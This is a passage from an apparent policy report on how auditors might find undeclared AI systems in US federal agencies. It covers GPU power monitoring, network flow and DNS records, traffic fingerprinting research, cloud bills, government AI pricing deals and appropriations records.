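The loud failure makes the monitor useless, but the auditor knows that something is wrong and can record the missing work. The silent failure is far more dangerous because the monitor appears to be working. A detector trained only on text generation gave idle time high scores, which raised the threshold so much that hidden training fell below it. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if inspectors forget to record one kind of work in one of the sets.

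Contaminated reference recordings have the same effect. If training runs during the recording, the detector may accept training as normal, or the threshold may be set too high to flag it. When training made up about 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor missed every window of one hidden run, the one that most resembled declared work. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work, so the auditor had no warning of the problem.

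An auditor can look for silent failures by running known training on the machine and checking that the monitor flags it. In the idle-time example, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, which exposed the fault immediately. The contaminated reference was harder to expose, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of plain training while missing the better-hidden run. The test workload therefore has to resemble whatever the auditor is worried about, so checking for a hidden chatbot requires testing with another chatbot.

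To prevent contamination, somebody has to make sure that only declared work runs during the recording. One visit isn't enough, because patterns vary from day to day. References that Kimpson made from about four minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same run, but 29% of the same declared work on other days. An inspector general would probably need to supervise several sessions and repeat them whenever the agency changed its software.

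### Telling one inference workload from another

Kimpson's study offers some evidence that the method can distinguish kinds of inference. When both parts of the reference lacked prompt reading, the monitor flagged all prompt reading, even though the same model was running on the same GPU. An auditor might therefore notice if a machine declared for one kind of inference began doing a very different kind.

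This is an easy case, because reading depends mainly on the chip's arithmetic speed and writing on its memory. Kimpson did not test the hard case, a second model that reads and writes in the usual way. The study's only language model has 168 million weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 17,000 times as many. The study's model also ran on a single GPU, whereas large models run on several.

An undeclared second model may be hard to distinguish from the declared one. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on Kimpson's scale, while hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Another chatbot would presumably look more like the declared one than training does, so its scores could easily fall within the declared range. An agency that runs a dozen models, with busy mornings and quiet nights, would also need a much broader reference, which makes an undeclared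 model more likely to resemble something in it. Kimpson did not test how the method performs as the reference grows.

Other research is somewhat encouraging because it indicates that different models leave different traces. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature readings to infer details of a language model's internal design, such as its layers. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a way to identify which language model is running from timing measurements. The method was 72% accurate on a different cloud provider from the one that supplied the examples. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method called WAVE that identifies families of inference work with 87 to 93% accuracy, but its measurements make the work take at least 13 times as long. It is unclear whether an auditor could recognise an unknown model's trace while a declared service with many users was running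 on the same chip.

The experiment would not be difficult, and Kimpson's equipment would be enough to start with. Researchers could record a declared chatbot under realistic use for a few weeks, add a second model at various levels of activity, and measure how often the monitor detected the second model. Until someone does this, there is no detection rate for a second model running alongside a declared chatbot, which is the case that matters most in a government audit.

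Even a good result would leave the problem of a declared model used for an undeclared purpose, such as the letter-drafting chatbot that staff use to rank benefits claims. Kimpson and colleagues point out that no detector can distinguish two loads that produce the same power trace. Ranking claims might involve longer prompts and shorter answers than drafting letters, which would shift the balance between reading and writing, but many innocent changes in how staff use the chatbot would shift it too.

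An alarm from a check against declared work also doesn't identify what ran. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, and its scores were similar to those for hidden training. Scientists who borrowed a GPU for a simulation would set off the same alarm as a secret model. The auditor would have to ask what was running and check the answer against job records.

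Auditors can rerun the declared inference instead of relying on power patterns. Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that an auditor with the right records can reproduce a model's output exactly, down to the rounding errors. Software can imitate the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, so the auditor doesn't need identical hardware for this check, although measuring energy use still requires a matching chip. Other requests in the same batch can affect the rounding, so a mismatch might also reveal requests that the agency left out.

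*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes going further by capturing evidence of every forward pass and linking it to the chip that ran the pass and the time it ran. An auditor could then check that only approved models had run. The system would record far more about an agency's work than a current probe does, and the agency would have to install it before the period under audit. To use it on an undeclared server, the auditor would first have to know that the server exists.

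## What network traffic reveals

Network records can lead an auditor to an undeclared system, because a model has to receive inputs and return outputs. Whether that data crosses a monitored network depends mainly on where the model runs.

### What encryption leaves visible

An auditor who intercepts traffic to an AI service can see each connection, but encryption hides the prompts and answers. A flow record lists the addresses of the two connected computers, the ports and protocol they used, the start and end times, and the number of bytes and packets sent each way. One record might show that a computer in a benefits office sent 6 kB to an outside address at 9:14 and received 40 kB over the next 20 seconds.

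Sometimes the IP address is enough to identify the service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved AI on office computers, notes that Anthropic documents a range of addresses for its API, which other programs use to access its models. Many other services share addresses with unrelated websites, so the auditor also needs the domain name to identify them.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as chatgpt.com into a numerical address. A computer normally makes a DNS lookup before it first connects to a service, and the agency's DNS server can log which computer looked up which name. The computer usually sends the name again, unencrypted, when it opens the connection. According to *One task to rule them all* (2025), these unencrypted names are still widespread, and network providers rely on them to classify traffic. A newer standard, Encrypted Client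 Hello, hides them, but the DNS lookup or the numerical address may still reveal the service.

Data leaving a network is called egress. Security staff watch it for signs of theft, such as the outbound spike reported at the National Labor Relations Board in 2025. Egress also includes every prompt that staff send to an outside model. Downloaded model weights are incoming traffic, so an alarm set only for large outbound transfers would miss them.

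### Staff who use a vendor's model

When an employee opens a chatbot at the office, the domain lookup goes to the agency's DNS server and the connection passes through its internet gateway. The agency can log both.

The Defense Department had to rely on network traffic records in January 2025. Employees connected work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days before the department blocked the site, according to a defence official quoted in The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). The department's IT experts were still determining how much staff had used the chatbot through a web browser. A letter published by Senator Budd's office (2025) asked how many employees had connected, and gave the department until 4 March to answer. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that the Agriculture Department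 had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January, which it blocked. The department did not say whether anyone had reached the service before the block began.

When an agency uses AI services run by outside vendors, an auditor doesn't have to estimate how much of a resource the declared work should have used, which is the hardest part of the accounting argument. The auditor can list every AI service that the agency's computers contacted during the year and cross off the vendors in the inventory. Any connection to a vendor still on the list is a discrepancy, however little data it carried.

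Traffic volume would be a poor substitute for that comparison. A model that writes 1,000 tokens a second produces only about 350 MB of text a day, which would be hard to notice in the 10 TB that 10,000 employees move in the earlier example. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) reports a measured average of 7,593 bytes for a prompt and response combined. If all 10,000 employees had 20 such exchanges a day, they would generate 1.5 GB, or 0.015% of the agency's daily traffic.

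Traffic volume is more useful when measured for a single machine. An agency that sent a vendor the 38,000 case files a day from the earlier example, and received an assessment of each, would upload about 1.2 GB and download 0.3 GB a day. That would be hard to notice in the agency's total traffic but would stand out in the flow records of a server that had never contacted the vendor before. The excess of uploads over downloads would be a weaker clue. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) measured nearly 10,000 sessions with AI services and found that the share of traffic going to the user ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the task and the stage of the session.

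Comparing names has gaps too. It requires a list of AI services, and such lists go out of date. Canale and Soulis compiled 184 entries, including 25 for companies that resell many models under their own names. A connection to a reseller doesn't show whose model was used. Microsoft's commercial tool for the same purpose recognises more than 31,000 applications but can't detect any missing from its catalogue. Even when the service was known, as with DeepSeek, the Transportation Department had some trouble at first blocking all the web addresses its application used.

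Traffic to a declared vendor can also hide an undeclared use, since an unlisted program that ranks benefits claims may contact the same service as a listed chatbot. Flow records identify the computer but not the program running on it. Software installed on the computer can link the traffic to a program, but it can miss programs that run intermittently. Canale and Soulis's detector, which scans a machine at intervals, detected one such AI agent in only about one in three scans.

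Some staff use of AI never reaches the agency's network. When a laptop is on a home connection, the agency has a record of its traffic only if the traffic passes through the agency's gateway or a monitoring program on the laptop reports it. The official who did government work with a personal Claude account at home would have left no trace at the gateway or in a monitoring program's reports.

### A model in a rented cloud

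An agency can use a model in a commercial cloud by paying the cloud company to run it or by renting GPUs and installing the weights itself. In the first case, the DNS lookup often still reveals the service. Microsoft, for example, gives each customer of its Azure OpenAI service a separate domain name with a common ending, so an auditor can search for that ending.

An agency can give a rented GPU server any name, and the server's address belongs to a cloud company that probably also hosts the agency's email, websites and databases. The flow record of an employee using a model on that server would therefore look much like the record of an employee opening a spreadsheet.

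The traffic may not cross the agency's gateway. If the case files are already in cloud storage, a program in the same cloud can pass them to the model and save the assessments in a cloud database, so the 1.5 GB a day would stay inside the vendor's buildings. The weights could also go straight from a public download site to the rented server without crossing the agency's network.

An auditor therefore needs records from inside the agency's cloud account. The large cloud companies let customers log traffic flows and DNS lookups within their rented networks, and those logs can show which machines exchanged data with the GPU server. But the agency usually has to turn the logging on, and the auditor has to know that the account exists.

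### A model on the agency's own network

When an agency runs a model on its own server, prompts and answers travel only between that server and the agency's other computers, so equipment at the internet gateway doesn't record them. Switches inside the building can produce flow records, which might show hundreds of staff computers connecting to an unlisted machine. The auditor would still have to find out whether that machine was running an AI model or something else, such as a new payroll system. A model that runs on the user's own computer produces no network traffic.

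An auditor has the best chance of noticing such a model when its weights are downloaded. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro total 1,561 GB and would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the flow record would show one machine receiving all that data. Backups, satellite images and scientific data can be just as large, so the auditor would also want the name of the site the data came from. Even that may not show whether the download was a model, because Hugging Face, a popular source of weights, also hosts other material.

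Smaller models are much harder to spot in network traffic. Nguyen and colleagues ran a 122-billion-weight version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a computer that fits on a desk. At four bits per weight, the model takes up about 61 GB and would download in eight minutes. In the example agency, 61 employees transfer that much data in a day. An agency that regularly updates its model would repeat the download, so the auditor would have more than one chance to detect it.

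An isolated network, such as one for classified work, has no connection to the internet. Staff have to bring a model's weights in on a disk or through a controlled transfer point, so the internet gateway records neither the delivery nor the model's use. Power readings and equipment lists are more likely to reveal a model there.

### Recognising a model from its packets

If names and addresses don't identify a service, the timing and size of its packets might. A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as the model generates it, which creates a pattern that remains visible when the traffic is encrypted. An auditor would have to distinguish that pattern from web browsing, video calls and everything else on an office network. The main recent studies tested easier or different problems than this one.

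Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts, 100 times each, to ten small open-weight models and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its only possible outputs were those ten models, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. Accuracy was still 92% with 20 models. In a separate test, rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93% to 70%.

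The same study indicates that an auditor could do little of this with flow records. Measurements of bursts, which are runs of packets sent in one direction, gave 94% accuracy on their own. Total volume and direction, which are close to what a flow record contains, gave only 30%. To reach 94%, the auditor would need to record every packet's size and time, which takes far more storage.

AI agents leave richer traffic patterns because they search the web, run code and produce files. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a classifier to recognise 50 agents. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.866 out of 1. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents it had never seen. That test is more realistic, but the unfamiliar traffic still came from AI agents.

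*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), by two Microsoft researchers, reports the lowest false-alarm figures. They tried to pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering from other conversations with the same model. For 17 of 28 models, they projected that every alarm would be correct even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. At that setting, the detector found 5 to 20% of the money laundering conversations.

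This projection rests on a small test. For several models, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% when the detector has to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 background questions would produce that drop. If the test had roughly that many, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.13% even when the test produced no false alarms. At that rate, there would be 13 false alarms for every 10,000 other conversations, and more than 98% of all alarms would be wrong. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their answers, which makes the attack somewhat less accurate.

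A low false-alarm rate is essential on an office network. If 10,000 employees each open 1,000 connections a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of those connections produces 10,000 false alarms daily.

Canale and Soulis offer further evidence that a service's identity is a better guide to AI use than behaviour is. They compared 12 simple AI agents with ordinary programs, some of which behaved exactly like an agent but contacted a non-AI service. Two rules based only on running programs and their connections flagged all the imitations. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. The test was small and ran on one computer, and a rule that also used packet timing might have done better than the two simpler rules.

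### What federal agencies already collect

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, already gathers flow records. Under the EINSTEIN programme, it installs equipment at participating agencies' internet access points and combines the data to look for anomalies across the government, according to CISA's *The EINSTEIN Program*. *CISA lays out post-EINSTEIN future* (Federal News Network, 2023) reported that CISA sought nearly $425 million in its 2024 budget request for a new system to analyse such data. Monitoring at access points works well for detecting staff connections to an outside vendor, but poorly for detecting a model running inside the building.

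CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme gives agencies tools to list their devices and monitor their networks, and combines the results in a federal dashboard (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *CDM 2.0*). When GAO audited the programme, officials at 21 of 23 agencies said they had not fully implemented its network security and data protection capabilities. GAO recommended clearer guidance on those capabilities and updated guidance on tracking cloud assets. The first recommendation was still open in May 2026.

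The rules on logging have recently become less demanding. OMB's 2021 memorandum M-21-31 required agencies to keep complete copies of network packets for 72 hours and other logs for at least 30 months. The other logs included DNS lookups and firewall records, according to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023). GAO found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for the memorandum's advanced level of logging.

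OMB rescinded the memorandum on 22 May 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The replacement, M-26-14, requires logs to show the source and destination of network traffic, with ports and session details, which is most of a flow record. Its minimum list doesn't include DNS lookups, although an agency's own logging plan may. Logs must be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Retention is now shorter, which matters most for models on an agency's own servers, because if a model was downloaded 13 months before an audit, the record of the download may already be gone.

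Nobody can yet say how well agencies comply with M-26-14. Its deadlines run from the publication of CISA's technical guidance, which *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates to 20 August 2026. Agencies have until 18 December 2026 to reach the lowest level and until 6 July 2027 to reach the advanced one. The lowest level requires 70% of a system's devices to be in a central inventory and searchable logs for half of those, so an agency could comply with logs from only 35% of its devices. At the advanced level, the minimum is 81%. An unlisted GPU server is especially likely to be among the devices without searchable logs, although other equipment might still log its connections.

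M-26-14 exempts national security systems and many systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are also mostly missing from the AI inventory. The Defense Department knew about the DeepSeek connections, which suggests that these organisations may keep good logs under their own rules.

With the records that civilian agencies should now have, an auditor could probably find undeclared regular office use of a well-known AI vendor. Finding a model in a rented cloud would require that account's logs. An auditor might find a model on the agency's own servers from internal flow records or a recent download of its weights, but records from the internet gateway would not reveal its everyday use. Gateway records would not reveal a model on an isolated network at all.

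### The privacy objection

Agency staff could reasonably object to an auditor searching their traffic. Decrypting it at the gateway, the most intrusive method, would expose every prompt, including medical questions, draft complaints and messages to a lawyer. An auditor checking only whether an undeclared system exists has little need to read these prompts.

Flow records are considerably safer to hand over than packet recordings because they omit both content and the sequence of packet sizes and times from which McDonald and Bar Or inferred what people were discussing. But a list of destinations can still be revealing. A year of DNS lookups could show that an employee had contacted a union, a clinic or a journalist. A person's choice of AI tools can also hint at their occupation. Zhang and colleagues used the preferences of 49 people to guess their type of occupation from 12 categories, and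 the right one was among the top three guesses 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

An auditor can reduce the intrusion by searching only for the names of AI services, counting connections by office, and identifying individual computers only when a service is missing from the inventory. Canale and Soulis's detector shows users a notice when it finds an unapproved agent, and it never reads their prompts. Under Microsoft's guidance, a similar tool runs without notifying anyone.

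Monitoring traffic in secret may protect an investigation into deliberate concealment, but it is harder to justify for a routine check of the inventory. It could also make the records less complete, because staff who discover that they are being watched may switch to their own phones. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI.

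## What cloud bills and purchase records reveal

An auditor can look for a model in a rented cloud without monitoring network traffic, because the cloud company bills for the GPUs and keeps its own record of the charges. The search works well when the price depends on use and the auditor knows which accounts exist, but neither condition is guaranteed in the federal government.

### How a bill is put together

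A large agency usually has many accounts with a cloud company, often one for each office or project. The company meters each resource that staff turn on and charges for it separately. GAO's *DOD Needs to Improve Tracking of Data User Fees* (2023) lists computing capacity, storage, transactions, networks, security and data transfer among the things vendors charge for. Each line item gives a price and the quantity of a type of resource, such as hours of a particular GPU or tokens from a model that the vendor runs.

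Staff can also attach labels, usually called tags, that name the project or office using a resource. The tags appear on the bill and help the agency divide the cost between projects. The vendor has no reason to check what staff write in them.

The vendor prepares the invoice from a usage log, which records when each resource started and stopped and which account it belonged to. An invoice for 5,760 GPU-hours could mean eight GPUs running for 30 days or 240 GPUs running for one day, and the log would show which.

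Charges for moving data are much less useful. GAO found that in February 2023 Microsoft charged nothing for data entering its Azure cloud and two cents per gigabyte for data moving between its North American regions. At those prices, moving the 1,561 GB of weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro into Azure would cost nothing. The model can write 0.7 GB of text a day, and moving all of it to another region would cost about $5 a year.

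### Matching a bill to the inventory

Suppose a benefits agency receives the bill below for a 30-day month. It uses the earlier GPU price of $4.25 an hour, and the other figures are invented.

| Account | Line item | Label | Quantity | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public letters | Vendor's AI model | letter-drafting | 900 million tokens | $4,500 |
| Public letters | Vendor's AI model | none | 300 million tokens | $1,500 |
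| Fraud team | GPU rental | fraud-model | 1,600 GPU-hours | $6,800 |
| Data office | GPU rental | test | 5,760 GPU-hours | $24,480 |
| Data office | Storage | test | 1,600 GB | $160 |
| Website | Ordinary servers | public-site | 30,000 hours | $3,000 |

The auditor would start with the four lines for GPUs and model use, which come to $37,280. The auditor would match these lines to inventory entries by vendor and system name, and then ask staff about the doubtful ones. If the inventory lists a letter-drafting chatbot and a fraud model, those two entries explain $11,300:

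$37,280 − $11,300 = $25,980

Nearly all of this remainder comes from one eight-GPU server that ran all month. The 1,600 GB of storage beside it is about the right size for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which is a reason to ask whether the server runs a language model, but that much storage could hold almost anything. The server might be running a weather simulation or exempt research. The unlabelled $1,500 may well be spending on the letter-drafting chatbot that its staff forgot to label.

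This calculation is much easier than the one for electricity or GPU-hours in a data centre, because the vendor has metered each piece of declared work separately. The extra server shows up even if the agency's total bill varies by far more than $24,480 from month to month.

The advantage depends on accurate labels, however. If somebody ran the extra server under the label "fraud-model", the auditor would have to notice that the fraud team's bill was too high, which would require an estimate of what the declared system should cost.

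Some evidence suggests that people who read cloud bills closely find machines that nobody needs. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, ran pilots at seven agencies in 2023 and 2024 in which finance and IT staff managed cloud spending together. GAO's *Federal Government Needs to Address Procurement Challenges* (2026) reports that Army officials could see idle virtual machines and turn them off. One Army division avoided $15.3 million in cloud costs and saved $11.3 million. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) adopted a policy for labelling cloud costs and reporting them to management. These agencies were trying to save money, but an auditor looking for undeclared AI also needs a bill detailed enough to identify one machine.

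### The vendor's copy

An agency's administrators can change labels and control the agency's copies of the bill, but the vendor keeps the usage log. The vendor has a financial reason to make the log complete, since it can't easily charge for use it didn't record. An auditor could use the log to trace an unexplained charge, such as the 8% billing anomaly reported at the National Labor Relations Board in 2025, to particular machines.

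The log may be harder to get if the agency buys through a reseller, because the agency may have no direct contract with the cloud company that keeps it. A reseller's invoice can also be less detailed than the cloud company's own. Officials at five agencies told GAO that resellers gave them better discounts than the cloud companies did, and Treasury uses a single outside company's contract to access several cloud providers.

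For an inspector general to rely on the contract rather than on legal compulsion, the contract should therefore list usage logs and billing records, for every account opened under it, as records the government can obtain, and say how long the vendor must keep them. It should bind any reseller and the cloud company behind it. It should also let the inspector general ask the vendor directly, because if the request goes through the office under audit, that office learns what the auditor is looking for.

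Some federal agencies already have contract language that covers access to cloud metadata and records. GAO found that 12 agencies had written standard clauses for cloud contracts, and that eight had clauses on the agency's ownership of metadata that contractors use. OPM's clause lets its chief information officer retrieve the agency's information, including metadata, through the contracting officer. The National Science Foundation's guidance has clauses that would require a provider to let agency officials monitor the provider's facilities, records and databases.

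The National Science Foundation's wording is closer to what an inspector general needs, since "records" could include a usage log. OPM's clause is about recovering the agency's own information, and a vendor could argue that a billing log is its own business record. OPM's clause also sends the request through the agency's management.

One recent agreement gives usage data to a body outside the agency using the AI. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to GSA's summary, its September deal requires OpenAI to give GSA data on utilisation and cost savings. If OpenAI breaks the data down by agency, an auditor could compare it with each agency's inventory without asking the agencies. A single government-wide total would be nearly useless for this.

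GSA has also proposed a standard clause for contracts in which a company provides or uses a large language model. The clause would require documentation, but Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft exempts trade secrets. A vendor might try to withhold detailed usage data on that basis. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 public comments on the proposal. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw it, and a contractors' coalition objected that its members could not compel AI companies to disclose as much as the clause would require. The clause was still a proposal in August 2026.

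### When use leaves little mark on the bill

The matching example works because every charge rose with use. Under a flat-price licence, the agency pays the same amount however much its staff use the product. A flat licence for 10,000 people would cost $1.8 million a year at $15 per user per month, OpenAI's standard licence fee before usage charges. An auditor could still see from the charge that the agency has the product, which is enough to check whether the inventory mentions it.

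Prepaid capacity causes a similar problem for rented GPUs. Cloud companies give discounts to customers who commit to a fixed amount of computing in advance. Once an agency has reserved a server, an undeclared model running in the server's spare hours may add nothing to the bill. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that reserved capacity and other measures had saved it about 40% a year, but GSA officials said complex procurement rules stop agencies from using many of these long-term discounts. Prepaid capacity is therefore probably a smaller problem in government than in business.

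When AI is built into software that an agency already pays for, the invoice shows the software's name and the price may not change. *Buy SI*, a price list and buying guide from GSA, reminds agencies that they might already have access to AI through existing tools. To find such products in purchase records, an auditor needs an up-to-date list of software that contains AI. Because GSA now calls AI "super intelligence", an auditor who searches those records for "AI" should also search for "SI".

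GSA's own discounts have created the largest gap in billing records. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency under its OneGov programme. Offers of Claude for $1 and Google's Gemini for $0.47 per agency followed the same month. GSA (2026) estimates that its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. An agency on the $1 offer could have increased its use that much without paying more.

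Two of those three offers have now ended. OpenAI moved to charging by the token on 1 October 2026, and Anthropic agreed to do the same later that month. GSA listed these terms on 25 November:

| Product | Price for federal agencies | Offer ends | What the charge shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | How much the agency used |
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | How much the agency used |
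| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | That the agency signed up |
| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | That the agency signed up |
| Grok for Government Teams (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | That the agency signed up |
| USAi (GSA's shared platform) | Platform fee plus usage costs | None listed | How much the agency used |

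According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company has cut its $15 licence fee to zero for governments and requires no minimum spending. An agency that signs up but never uses ChatGPT should therefore be charged nothing, so any charge means somebody has used it.

USAi, which gives agencies access to several companies' models, was free from August 2025 until September 2026 (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*), so an agency that used it then would have no bill for it. GSA handles the purchasing, so an auditor examining that period should probably start with GSA's records.

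Free accounts that staff open for themselves leave no invoice with anyone in government, as with the Clearview trials.

When a contractor runs the model and charges the agency for a finished service, the GPU rental appears on the contractor's bill, and the agency might see only a single line for "claims processing". The Air Force had this problem even with ordinary cloud hosting. Officials told GAO in 2023 that the outside company that ran the Air Force's Cloud One service presented the costs as one overall figure, including its own overhead, so they could not see into the data.

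Undeclared models that contractors run for an agency may be the hardest to find. Contractors helped develop most of the deployed systems whose developers are known, but the inventory doesn't show how many of those contractors also run the models. Finding them would require the contractors' own cloud bills, which may not show a separate charge for the agency's work if a contractor serves several customers from the same GPUs.

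### How well agencies track cloud spending

Auditors have repeatedly found that agencies don't know exactly what they spend on cloud computing. Annual federal spending on cloud contracts has grown from $2.3 billion to more than $10 billion over the past decade. In June 2026, GAO reported that 17 of 24 large agencies had trouble managing and tracking those costs. Interior Department officials, for example, said that each cloud company presented its cost data differently.

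GAO had planned to total cloud spending from the government's central contract database, but found the data too imprecise and left the amounts out of its report. Each contract in the database can have only one product code, for whatever makes up most of its value. A $10 million contract with $6 million of consulting and $4 million of cloud services is therefore counted as no cloud spending, while one with the proportions reversed is counted as $10 million. Thirteen agencies told GAO they had contracts with such mismatches.

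A search for cloud purchases could miss a GPU rental inside a large consulting contract. GSA moved the central contract database to a new website in February 2026 but did not change the code fields. Agencies are supposed to check the quality of their data every year. Of the 70 agencies that reported fiscal year 2023 contract data, 23 did not complete the required report and another 11 did not respond when GAO asked for a copy. Nine agencies said their own records of cloud spending were better than the central database, so an auditor should ask for those as well.

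The Defense Department's record is worse, or at least auditors have documented it for longer. In a December 2015 audit, its inspector general could identify only a limited number of cloud contracts because the department had no common definition of cloud services and no central store of contract data (C4ISRNET, 2016). In June 2022, GAO found that the department was probably still underreporting its cloud spending.

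For fiscal year 2022, the department told OMB that it planned to spend $1.1 billion on cloud services and migration, while the central database showed more than $3 billion committed to its cloud contracts. Some of the difference may be innocent, because the $1.1 billion covered only unclassified spending and the database has the single-code problem.

In 2023, GAO examined the tools that the Defense Department and the military services used to track cloud costs. Each tool covered only particular contracts. The Army's tool was the most promising for an auditor because it showed the hourly cost of each cloud product. The Air Force's tool gave monthly figures by project, and the Navy's was still in testing. The tool for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a department-wide contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, did not list data-transfer fees separately.

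The department has since cancelled Cloud One, and its users must move to the joint contract, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force's $1.4B 'Cloud One' Contract*. Having more users on one contract should make their accounts easier for an auditor to find. In January 2026, the department's inspector general also opened an audit of cloud contracts awarded without competition (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the DoD's Sole Source Awards for Cloud Computing*, 2026).

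None of these audits was designed to find AI. Their findings are less damaging to the method than they may appear, because an agency that can't add up its cloud spending can still have good bills for each account. The greater danger is that an auditor never learns that an account exists. The auditor could ask each large cloud company and reseller for every account it bills to the agency, instead of starting from the agency's list, but this would still miss accounts in a contractor's name.

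### Whether pricing is making bills uninformative

Bills have become much more useful for finding AI now that token pricing has returned. A year ago, agencies could get the best-known chatbots for a dollar or less, and the invoice was the same for a pilot with ten users as for a department with 100,000. GSA says it made the near-free deals so that agencies could try AI before a long purchasing process, and that charging for use is the logical next step now that AI is part of their regular operations. The token discounts don't affect an auditor much, because a token at half price still appears on the bill.

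Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the research firm Gartner complains that vendors are not transparent about how they calculate and bill token use. That would matter a great deal to an auditor estimating how much computation ran, but much less to one checking whether an agency uses a service missing from its inventory. Wilkinson also quotes an analyst at Forrester, another research firm, who warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of costs. A sudden rise in an agency's token bill is therefore weak evidence of a new system, since a single heavy user could cause it.

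A token bill may combine an account's declared and undeclared uses in one line. The agency could separate them by requiring a different account or label for each inventory entry, which would cost little and also help it control spending.

Billing is probably the best signal for GPUs that an agency rents by the hour, because the vendor has to charge somebody for them even if the agency's own meters and internet gateway record nothing. For chatbots, the usefulness of bills depends on what GSA does when the flat-price offers from Google, Perplexity and xAI end in February and March 2027. If GSA renews them on the same terms, the vendors' usage logs will remain the main evidence of how heavily agencies use those products.

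## Tracing appropriations

A cloud bill only helps an auditor who knows which vendor to ask. An auditor who doesn't can start with the money Congress gives an agency and follow it to the vendors. Agencies can normally spend only what Congress has granted them, so the payment for a hidden server is probably somewhere in the agency's accounts. Whether an auditor could tell what the payment was for is much less certain.

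### From Congress to a public website

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend up to a certain amount for a stated purpose, which is often very broad. Roll Call's *White House opens funding spigot for DOGE expenses* (2025) quotes the usual wording for one White House fund, which covers "integrated, efficient, secure, and effective uses of information technology". That could include a GPU server or a payroll system. Congress sometimes provides money specifically for AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports a recent total of about $1.7 billion across the government. But an auditor who followed only that money would miss any AI an agency bought from its general funds.

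OMB then apportions the money by deciding how much the agency may use in a given period, and sometimes adds footnotes about how the agency should spend it. In 2022, Congress began requiring OMB to post apportionments online within two business days of approving them (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2025). In January 2026, a judge ruled that OMB must also disclose an agency's spending plan if a legally binding footnote refers to it. The ruling concerned at least 131 of 2,245 documents, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy Project v. U.S. Office of Management and Budget*. A spending plan might list projects that are missing from the apportionment.

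The agency creates an obligation when it signs a contract or places an order that legally commits it to pay. An order for equipment usually lists the items, so it is the first record where an auditor is likely to see the word "GPU". The agency also reports the contract to the government's central database, but under a single product code.

After delivery, an official certifies a voucher to confirm that the payment is correct and lawful. Under the U.S. Code's *Vouchers* section, government disbursing officials may normally pay only on a certified voucher. The vendor's invoice, which supports the voucher, may list the equipment again.

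Agencies report their spending to USAspending.gov, a public website, but 49 of the 152 agencies in the government's fiscal year 2022 accounts had reported nothing to it, according to Arkin's GAO testimony, *Federal Information Transparency* (2026). More than 20 of the 49 were in the executive branch, with net spending of over $5 billion. The Defense Department reports its contracts but delays the data by 90 days for security reasons (Bloomberg Government, *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record*, 2026).

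| Stage | Main record | What it usually shows | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|---|
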